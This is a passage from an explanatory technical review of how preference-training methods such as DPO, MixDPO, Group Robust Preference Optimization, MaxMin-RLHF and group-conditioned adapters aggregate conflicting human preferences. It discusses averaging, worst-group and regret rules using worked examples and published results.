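DPO goes wrong here because it treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of the average person. These differ because σ is curved. Shirali and colleagues add a term to correct for the curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u]$$

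Here $\Delta_u$ is one answer's lead in reward over another for user type $u$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average lead over types, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term on the right. When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement between types moves the vote closer to 50–50 and makes the average lead look smaller than it is.

Developers also can't estimate the variance from anonymous labels, at least with the standard family of estimators that Shirali and colleagues consider, but they can if they know which labels came from the same person. If people in the two 60% populations answered the same question twice, independently, 36% of the first population would choose A both times, compared with 51% of the second. Developers can avoid repeating questions by training an extra model on linked labels from different prompts.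 The model predicts how often one person would give a particular pair of labels, and developers calculate the variance from its predictions. They don't need to know who the person is or what group they belong to.

The correction is approximate and can be inaccurate when people's preferences differ widely. In the second population, predicting from the average lead alone gives A 36% of the votes. Adding the correction raises the prediction to 76%, but the true figure is 60%.

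Shirali and colleagues tested the method only in their small simulation with 40 possible answers, where ordinary DPO had favoured the middle type's ideal answer over outer answers with a higher average reward. With the correction at the strength the theory recommends, the trained model correctly favoured the outer answers. Stronger corrections brought it even closer to the ideal result, which suggests that the theory doesn't reliably predict the best strength. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works on a language model.

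### Using only the labels on which everyone agrees

A developer with much more information can do better in principle. Suppose there are $n$ equally common user types and one member of each labels every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose A})}{\Pr(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\,n\bar\Delta}$$

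These odds depend only on the average lead. The developer can therefore discard every pair on which any annotators disagree and train on the rest, multiplying the margin in the DPO loss by $n$. With enough data, this loss leads to the model that maximises average reward, so it is statistically consistent.

Relying on unanimous panels can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose the second population consists of ten types, seven favouring A by 1.78 and three favouring B by 6. Unanimous panels choose B about 250 times as often as A, correctly identifying B as the answer that is better on average. But only about one panel in 770,000 is unanimous.

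Shirali and colleagues looked for a consistent loss that could also use panels whose annotators disagree, and proved that none exists when there are more than three user types. The theorem covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the prompt and answers only through the trained and reference models' probabilities. A single model has only one margin for each pair of answers, but the probability of a particular split depends on the difference in reward that each user type assigns to the two answers. A developer who trains directly on preferences therefore has to choose between a consistent method and one that uses the labels efficiently.

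They added the agreement loss to their HH-RLHF experiment with three simulated user types. The table gives the share of test pairs that each model ordered the same way as the true average reward:

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Each 4.3-point gain amounts to 368 more test pairs. The method's main weakness is that it discards pairs on which the three types disagree, but the experiment avoided this by resampling their choices for every pair until they agreed. The gain therefore measures how much agreement labels help when extra labelling costs nothing. DPO with unanimous labels still did far worse than a reward model with anonymous labels.

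The researchers suggest a less direct method that may be more practical. A developer can train a separate reward model for each user type, average their scores, relabel the preference pairs using the average, and then run DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data and is consistent, provided the developer can learn each type's rewards. It also fits the argument for a single model, since the developer needs to know people's types only when collecting labels, not when people use the model.

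### Treating preference strength as a distribution

Many datasets lack the information these methods need. HH-RLHF, for instance, has no annotator information for individual labels. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need annotator information. The method uses the mixed logit model, which economists use to describe consumers who differ in their sensitivity to things like price.

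In ordinary DPO, β also controls how sharply predicted choices respond to a difference between two answers. MixDPO replaces this fixed number with a probability distribution, which it learns during training. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,d)\big]$$

where $d$ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the same change for the rejected one. The researchers tried two shapes for the distribution. The lognormal version averages over 16 random draws of β at each update and takes 2% longer to train than DPO, while the gamma version uses an exact formula and takes 10% longer.

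This lets annotators differ in how decisive they are, but not in which answer they favour. Every possible β is positive, so under the model everyone leans the same way on a given pair. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the method as modelling how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality. MixDPO would raise the probability of A in both of the 60% populations. Because σ flattens out, spreading β around the same average also requires a larger $d$ to predict a 60% vote, so on a pair like this MixDPO would exaggerate the majority's lead slightly more than DPO does.

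Its experiments used two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training, on 425 test examples from each dataset. The win rates were:

| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal MixDPO | Gamma MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
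| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH (HH-RLHF), Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH (HH-RLHF), Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The only statistically significant gains are with Pythia, for both versions on PRISM and for the gamma version on Community Alignment. The gamma version's two losses on Anthropic HH are large and also significant. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different win rates for what appear to be the same settings. The gamma version's lead on PRISM with Pythia, for example, is 5 points there instead of 11. The appendix also includes a lognormal version with a distribution fixed in advance. It scored 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, against 61% for the learned version at the main setting, so the improvement may not come from learning the distribution.

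Imai and colleagues measured each subgroup's preference margin, which is how much more log-probability a model gives to the answer a person preferred than to the one they rejected. Under ordinary DPO, education groups with few annotators tended to have margins below the overall average on both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM with Pythia, neither version of MixDPO reduced the average margin of any age, gender, education or employment subgroup, and most margins rose. This is encouraging, but margins also grow when a model simply moves further from its starting point in the same direction. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so even a gain for every subgroup would not show what happened where two groups wanted opposite answers.

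The learned distribution may be more useful as a diagnostic. Its variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which have more varied annotators and more value-laden prompts. Vague prompts and careless labels could also produce a wide distribution, so the variance isn't a direct measure of conflicting values.

### How far training can fall short

The proof that nobody can learn the average from anonymous labels relies on rewards of unlimited size. If there is a limit to how much anyone can care, there is also a limit to the damage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that someone prefers one answer to another with probability $\sigma(k \times \text{difference in utility})$. In the reward units used so far, $k$ is the largest lead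 that one answer can have over another for anyone. (They write β for $k$, which has nothing to do with DPO's β.)

A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model it produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

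$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

The expression compares the slope of σ at zero, where people are nearly indifferent, with its average slope from zero to $k$. The more the curve flattens, the less a strong preference shows up in the votes. With no limit on how far the model may move from the reference, DPO's distortion is provably at most the square of this bound. For large $k$, DPO's distortion is at least about $k$, or twice the best possible.

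| Largest reward lead, $k$ | Best possible guarantee | Ceiling for DPO without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people's preferences are mild, then, anonymous labels are nearly good enough. They become a serious problem when some people care a great deal.

DPO's guarantee is much worse when training has to keep the model close to the reference model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$. In an example with three answers and $k$ at 6, 99% of people have utility 1 for C, 1/6 for A and 0 for B, while the other 1% value only B. B beats C in 1.24% of their comparisons, and A beats C in 1.16%. If almost every comparison involves C, DPO therefore gives B a higher implicit reward than A. If the reference model also almost never writes C, the limit on drift leaves a choice between A and B, and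 training moves the model to B. The average utility is then 0.01, whereas A would have given 0.165. The example requires the compared answers to be very different from the ones the reference model writes. Developers usually sample the compared answers from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be in that case.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, with or without a drift limit. It aims to produce a model whose answers would win at least half of comparisons against those of any other model within the same limit. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, so the trained model's average utility cannot be too much lower. The method can still choose the worse answer. For the second 60% population, Nash learning without a drift limit would choose A every time because A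 wins the vote.

These ratios also depend on where zero utility is set. If every answer gave everyone an extra half unit of utility, the choices would be the same but the ratios would be closer to 1. Comparisons cannot reveal that constant, and Shirali and colleagues object to worst-case and product rules for this reason. The bounds are better for comparing methods than for estimating how much welfare a real model loses.

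All of these results assume that every user gets the same model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that chatbots with user accounts can often draw on settings and stored memories. When two equally common types of user each value only their own favourite answer, a single model for both can achieve an average utility of at most 0.5, while a model given each user's type achieves 1. Their algorithm meets the best possible bound for every named group at once, even when groups overlap, as long as group membership is known in training and in use. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee is a mild test of conflicting values, but the result weakens the argument that a developer must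 serve everyone alike.

### A small group with much at stake

Gölz and colleagues prove their general lower bound using a population in which most people are nearly indifferent and a small group cares intensely. With $k$ at 6, suppose about 3% of people have utility 1 for one answer and 0 for all the others. The other 97% have utility 0 for that answer and 0.01 for each of the others. The minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits 50–50. The answer that the 3% want has about three times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the votes.

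If the developer did know everyone's rewards, averaging would help this group more than a majority vote would, but the protection weakens as the group gets smaller. In the example with the offensive answer, nine in ten people gain 0.5 from it and the remaining tenth lose 10.5, so the inoffensive answer has the higher average reward. If the offended group were less than about 4.5% of the population, the offensive answer would have the higher average, even though each offended person would still lose 10.5. At 1%, with β at 0.1 and equal reference odds, a model that maximised average reward perfectly would give the offensive answer 98% of the time.

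These rewards also probably do not measure how much people have at stake. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. If one person picks the answer with British spelling 399 times out of 400, and another avoids a deeply insulting answer just as reliably, both preferences get a reward difference of about 6, and averaging would give them equal weight. A developer who wanted to measure harm would need other evidence, such as ratings or interviews.

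Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine rewards a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Their theorem allows this because a weighted average is still affine. The ranking would change only if each person in the offended 1% counted almost five times as much as anyone else.

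## The view that training should protect the worst-served group

In the example with the offensive answer, averaging stops protecting the offended people once they make up less than about 4.5% of the population. Supporters of worst-group training think a group's protection shouldn't depend on its size. They would judge each answer by how well it serves the group that fares worst under it. By that standard, the inoffensive answer wins whether the offended group is 10% of the population or 1%. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, call this the egalitarian or max-min rule.

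One argument for the rule is that an average can look good while one group does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained single reward models on labels from two groups of simulated users with different preferences, and varied the groups' sizes. The table gives the share of each group's test pairs that the model ordered correctly, and the average when each group counts in proportion to its size:

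| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Average accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, but accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Supporters also argue that a group's share of the data shouldn't set its weight, because that share often reflects how researchers collected the data. One training set built from GlobalOpinionQA has 712 questions for Japan and 309 for China, but that difference doesn't justify giving Japanese opinion more than twice the weight of Chinese opinion.

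*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) illustrates a drawback of the rule with three people's utilities. Max-min ranks (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. A refinement called leximin fixes this by comparing the next-worst-off person when the worst-off are tied. But leximin still ranks (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) above (1, 0, 0), which has the higher average.

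### How Group Robust Preference Optimization works

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to DPO. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, now usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different algorithm.) Each preference pair is labeled with its annotator's group, and the developer adds the group's name to the prompt.

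Let $L_g$ be the DPO loss averaged over the pairs from group $g$. Pooled DPO minimises the average over all pairs, so a group with 10% of the pairs supplies 10% of the terms. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the largest group loss instead:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) = \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In training, the weights move towards that group gradually. The simplest version repeats three steps:

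1. Calculate each group's loss under the current model.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the model, multiplying each group's average loss by its new weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 1.1. With η at 0.5, the value Ramesh and colleagues used for DPO in their simulations, the multipliers are $e^{0.2} = 1.221$ and $e^{0.55} = 1.733$. The weights become 0.611 and 0.867, which rescale to 0.413 and 0.587. If the losses didn't change, the second group's weight would reach 0.668 after two updates and 0.971 after ten. Normally the extra weight brings the second group's loss down, and the weights then shift more slowly.

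If the first group supplied 900 pairs and the second 100, pooled DPO would give the second group 10% of the weight. After one update here, the second group has 58.7%, so each of its pairs counts about 13 times as much as one from the first group.

For language models, Ramesh and colleagues use a version that draws one pair at a time and updates only the weight of the group the pair came from. It scales up the loss for smaller groups because it draws from them less often. They prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, under assumptions that hold when training changes only the model's last layer.

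They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. As a compromise, they propose minimising $(1-\chi)$ times the average group loss plus χ times the largest group loss. With two groups and χ at 0.5, neither group's weight can fall below 0.25. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

### Named and unnamed groups

If the prompt names the group, the model can give religious users the spiritual answer to the grief prompt and secular users the secular one. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in this case, the best policy for the worst-served group is also the best under the ordinary training goal, provided the model is fully flexible and the rewards are known. The group weights still matter in practice because the groups share the same model parameters and a limited amount of training.

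Leaving out the group's name creates a real conflict. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of two groups that prefer answer A, and let $m$ be the model's single margin for A over B. The formula for the average loss on a prompt gives

$$L_1(m) - L_2(m) = -(p_1 - p_2)\,m$$

If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer A, any margin in A's favour gives the second group the higher loss, and any margin in B's favour gives the first group the higher loss. The higher of the two losses is therefore lowest at a margin of zero, where both are ln 2, or about 0.693. The model keeps the reference model's odds, whatever the sizes of the groups. This prevents training from favouring the majority's answer, but it doesn't make the minority's answer more likely than before.

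When both groups lean the same way, minimizing the largest group loss makes the model match the preference of the less decided group. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other prefer A, the largest loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% preference for A.

### Results on simulated groups and national surveys

Ramesh and colleagues first trained small models on 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with importance sampling, which gives every group the same fixed total weight. When the groups differed only in size, at 80% and 20% of the data, importance sampling did nearly as well as the new method. The new method's adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. A developer whose only concern is a group's small share of the data may not need adaptive weights.

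The main simulation is a weak test of conflicting values because its formulas give both groups the same reward for every answer. The groups differ only in the features that describe the answers to the model. An appendix variant uses identical features and opposed rewards, so one model has to serve two groups it can't tell apart. In that variant, the robust version of DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error, which is the reward the worst-served group loses when it gets the answer the model ranks highest instead of the one the group prefers most. The robust version of IPO overfitted and had a larger error than ordinary IPO.

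The experiment on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA questions for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and a small open model, Gemma-2B. Each prompt named the country, and each response was the letter of an option. The chosen response was always the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was a random other option. This removed all disagreement within each country from the training data. Training used the IPO loss with β at 0.01, and ordinary IPO was the only baseline.

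Over five runs, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy, and the gap between the best- and worst-served countries narrowed. The paper presents these results as graphs, and its text gives no figure for the improvement or for any decline in performance for the other countries. A tenth of the data was held out for testing, so each country had only about 30 to 70 test questions.

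Weight moved towards the second and fifth groups, which the model predicted badly before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Gaps in the model's starting knowledge would then have been a bigger problem than any group's small share of the data.

### MaxMin-RLHF: several reward models, one language model

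Chakraborty and colleagues' method, also published in 2024, keeps RLHF's separate reward models. The developer needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not which group anyone belongs to. The method assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their labels. Each reward model is then trained on its annotators' labels, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. To train the language model, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to increase that reward.

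The paper motivates this with what it calls an impossibility result. For group $u$, let the alignment gap be how much better the group would do with a model trained for it alone than with one trained on a single pooled reward, after the usual penalty for drift. The gap has a lower bound:

$$\text{gap}_u \ge C\,\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $C$ combines constants that describe the models. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, the bound rises by 80%. The theorem shows that a pooled reward fails groups with distinctive preferences, but it doesn't show that max-min works. MaxMin-RLHF also trains one language model for everyone, so when groups want incompatible answers, it can change the size of each group's gap but can't close them all.

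Its first experiment avoids that difficulty. In a film-review task with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. Each group was indifferent to what the other cared about, so one review could satisfy both groups.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and three pairs of contrasting preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. After four rounds, the method had sorted all the users into the correct groups. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4 for each group. In the 10:1 column, the second group is the minority.

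| Preference pair and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points without visibly lowering the majority's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split users, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second groups gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points, so only the consistent direction of the differences is at all persuasive.

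Separate reward models are also less reliable for small groups, because each learns only from its own group's labels. The group most likely to need protection then has the least reliable model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning features common to all groups, so that every group's labels help estimate every reward. It beat MaxMin-RLHF on the minority's average score and win rate in sentiment, mathematics and dialogue tasks, especially when the minority was small.

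### Collecting more feedback from badly represented people

Developers can also act earlier, when they decide whose labels to pay for. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for 20% of the preference pairs and uses a language model's guesses for the rest. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Each person's utility $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of their labels, and human labels count as having no error. The developer chooses which labels to buy in order to maximise

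$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho}$$

where ε is a small constant, $w_i$ is any priority the developer gives to person $i$, and a logarithm replaces the fraction when ρ is zero. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average matters. Lower values favour people whose labels are worse, and as ρ approaches minus infinity the formula becomes max-min. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) combines parties' rewards with the same family of rules.

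Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition estimates the error in each guess by comparing it with three other language models' predictions. It then collects the label with the largest estimated gain in $J$, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with synthetic preferences. In their African collection, choosing labels at random raised average utility from 81.9% to 85.5%, while the new method raised it to 90.4% at ρ = 1.

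Moving from the average towards max-min made much less difference. Changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. One reason is that, with ε at 0.5 as in the experiments, the formula gives a person at 77% utility only about 26% more weight than one at 82%, even when ρ is −5. Doubling the priority of a designated tenth of the people had a far larger effect. Their utility rose by 9 to 10 points and they received over a third of the purchased labels, while average utility and the utility of the worst-represented tenth fell.

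These differences almost disappeared after DPO on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Across four settings of ρ and the group priority, each measure of how well the trained model predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. In the same tests, choosing labels with the new method instead of at random improved prediction by at least 0.37 points. So finding informative labels mattered more than deciding whose errors count most, at least for simulated people who started with fairly similar utilities.

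### Worst-case reward, loss and regret

The main objection to max-min comes from the proof by Shirali and colleagues: adding a constant to one type's values changes nobody's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. Suppose type 1 values answers A and B at 4 and 2, and type 2 values them at 1 and 2.5. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to both of type 2's values:

| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Lowest value | Type 2 plus 5 | New lowest value | Largest regret, both cases |
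|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 2 | 2 |

Max-min picks B before the change and A after it. This is a problem for MaxMin-RLHF, which compares rewards learned from choices. A developer can set the missing constant by convention, such as by giving every group's reward an average of zero, but the convention then partly determines which group counts as worst off.

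Using regret avoids the problem. Regret is the value of a person's best available answer minus the value of the answer they get, so any constant added to all of that person's values cancels. Type 1 loses 2 if the model gives B, and type 2 loses 1.5 if it gives A, so minimising the largest regret picks A in both cases. A language model can also give each answer some of the time. If we ignore the penalty for drift, max-min would give A 14% of the time in one case and always in the other, while the regret rule would give A 57% of the time in both.

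The regret rule is a different ethical standard, though. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. An egalitarian would choose the first. The regret rule is indifferent, because either answer leaves half the people 1 unit worse off than their favourite would. One comparison per annotator can't settle the matter, since the votes split evenly, so the survey suggests asking people to choose the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, to learn more about the strength of their preferences. But adding 5 to all of someone's utilities wouldn't change their choice among three answers either, so an egalitarian needs other evidence of how well off people are, such as ratings that mean the same thing to everyone.

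Regret also depends on which answers are available. Adding an answer C to the first example, worth 0 to type 1 and 5 to type 2, makes the largest regrets 4 for A, 2.5 for B and 4 for C. The rule then switches from A to B, even though C doesn't win. The proof assumes that an answer's score depends only on the rewards for that answer, so it doesn't apply to regret.

The objection doesn't apply to a worst-group DPO loss either, because that loss contains only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to both of type 2's values leaves it unchanged. But a group's loss measures how well the model predicts the group's labels, not how well it serves the group. As with pooled DPO, a model trained at a low β can predict a group's split perfectly and still almost never give the answer that the group's minority wants.

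### When a high loss comes from noisy labels

A group can have a high loss because the model fits other people's preferences instead of its own, or because its own labels are inconsistent. Suppose one group's labels split 95–5 on every prompt. The lowest loss any model could reach is about 0.20, and the current loss is 0.55. A second group's annotators are hurried, and their labels split 60–40. Its lowest possible loss is 0.673, and its current loss is 0.68. Group Robust Preference Optimization would shift weight from the first group to the second, where almost no improvement is possible.

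Agarwal and Zhang proposed a remedy for machine learning in general in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains that they subtract each group's best achievable loss from its actual loss, and estimate the best achievable loss by training a separate model on that group. The differences, called regrets, are 0.35 and 0.007 here, so the weight moves to the first group. EM-DPO, which infers user types from labels, also uses regret. Using regret changes the result even when both groups favour the same answer. For the unnamed groups that preferred A by 90% and 60%, minimising the largest loss gave a prediction of 60%, while minimising the largest regret gives 76%.

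Maximizing the lowest group reward may similarly favor groups with unclear preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports a proof that, in its setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences imply the most spread-out distribution of answers.

Comparing a group's loss with 0.693 requires no extra model. A model that stayed at the reference would have that loss on every group, so random labels alone can't push a group's best achievable loss above it. The loss of 1.1 in the worked example therefore means that the model confidently orders many of that group's pairs the wrong way round. If a separate model trained on the group did much better on new pairs, conflict with the other group would likely explain the high loss.

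A high loss in the separate model would be harder to interpret, since it could come from careless annotators or from two factions within the group that firmly disagree. These causes call for opposite remedies in training. Yao and colleagues contrast methods that limit the influence of noisy pairs with methods that try to represent real disagreement. Methods that limit noise could remove a faction's preferences as if they were mistakes.

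Regret is also hardest to estimate for small groups. A separate model trained on a few dozen pairs can memorise them, which makes the best achievable loss look close to zero and the group's regret look too large. The same model may do badly on new pairs, which makes the regret look too small. A developer could give a small group too much or too little weight, depending on which pairs they used for the estimate.

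## The view that a model should adapt to each group

Worst-group training can stop a majority's preferences from overriding a minority's. But when two groups want opposite answers and the model can't distinguish between them, the best it can do is keep the reference model's odds of giving each answer, which satisfies neither group. Supporters of adapting to each group want the model's answer to depend on the user's group instead. Suppose 70% of bereaved users firmly want a secular answer and 30% a spiritual one. A model that treats them all alike can satisfy at most 70% of them, while one that answers according to each user's group can satisfy everyone.

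Adapting to each group gains less when opinions are real, because members of the same group also disagree with each other. If half of a model's users were American and half Russian, always choosing the economy on the survey question about democracy and the economy would match the views of about 62% of them. Choosing democracy for the Americans and the economy for the Russians would match about 71%.

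Researchers have proposed four designs for a model that adapts:

- describe the group in the prompt of one shared model,
- train a separate adapter for each group, meaning a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model,
- add a small module that learns a new group's preferences from a few examples,
- infer what the user wants from the request itself.

### Why opposite labels stop cancelling

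Group-conditioned DPO makes the annotator's group $g$ an input alongside the prompt. The loss over $N$ preference pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l,\,g)} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,g)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,g)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss, except that the probabilities depend on $g$. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe GDPO in *A-IPO* using the same formula, with a belief in place of the group.

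Suppose annotators from two groups label the same pair in opposite ways. If a model trained on the pooled labels favours answer A by a margin of 2, its loss is 0.13 on the label for A and 2.13 on the label for B, an average of 1.13. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 on both, so training moves the margin towards zero. If the model also receives the group as an input, its margin can be 2 for the first group and −2 for the second, and the loss is 0.13 on both labels.

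The same happens when members of each group disagree with one another. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer A, the labels split evenly and the pooled margin settles at zero. Separate margins settle at 1.39 for the first group and −1.39 for the second, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50. But a low β still exaggerates each group's majority, so the 20% who disagree with their group almost never get the answer they want.

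The calculation also assumes that the model has learned to use the group's name. If a shared model ignores the name, the two margins are equal and the labels cancel as before. Separate adapters avoid this problem, but then no group benefits from another's labels. Wang and colleagues prove that an extra input cannot worsen the best achievable fit, since a model can always ignore it. Their proof doesn't cover training on a small dataset, where a model may learn chance differences between groups.

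### Group descriptions and separate adapters

Describing the group in the prompt requires no training. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, put a one-line persona naming an attribute and its value in the system message, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. This relies on what the model already associates with the label. Ramesh and colleagues instead trained with the country's name in every prompt, so that the preference pairs could change those associations. Both methods need the group's name in the prompt every time someone uses the model.

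An adapter stores a group's preferences in its weights, so the prompt needn't mention the group. The developer must still know which adapter to load. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used OpinionQA to train an adapter for each of 13 US groups. A language model rewrote the survey questions as conversational requests and wrote replies arguing for each option. In each preference pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another option.

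This gave 13,500 to 28,170 pairs per group, but the researchers drew 30 pairs from each question, so the largest set covers a group's opinions on only 939 questions. In their comparison, the adapters matched the groups' most common answers more often than the personas did, though the adapters also had far more information.

Each adapter is small because the researchers used LoRA, which represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter with an inner dimension of 16 stores 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. The adapters take up a noticeable amount of storage only when there are dozens of groups.

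### Learning a new group from a few answers

Training an adapter for every group is impractical when there are many groups and little data on each. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced the few-example design to deal with this. (Despite its name, the method is unrelated to Group Robust Preference Optimization.)

The language model stays frozen. It converts each question and possible answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate transformer module then predicts how much a group favours that answer. In training, the developer repeatedly picks a group, reveals its preferences on $k$ examples and has the module predict the rest. The module learns by maximising

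$$\mathbb{E}_{g,k}\left[\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_i,\ (x_1,y_1^g),\ldots,(x_k,y_k^g)\big)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is an embedding and $y_i^g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose the answer. Because the groups and examples keep changing, the module learns to work out a group's other opinions from a few known ones. To add a new group, the developer supplies some of its answers as input, without any further training.

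Zhao, Dang and Grover tested this on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and testing on the rest. For each new group, the module received 15 examples when it used Alpaca-7B's embeddings and 20 when it used Llama2-13B-chat's. Its predictions scored 7.1% higher than the second-best method's on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. The second-best method on the US data, which fine-tuned the language model itself to learn from examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train. Just adding the examples to the prompt made predictions for the US groups worse than giving the model no information about the group.

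These results come from real survey answers, but many members of the "unseen" test groups also belonged to training groups, since every American in the survey has an income, a race and a sex. All groups also answered the same questions, and the module had apparently been trained on other groups' answers to the test questions, so it may do less well on new ones.

The module also only predicts preferences. To change what a chatbot writes, a developer would have to use its predictions to rank candidate answers or as a reward in further training. Zhao, Dang and Grover tested only multiple-choice questions and leave longer answers to future work.

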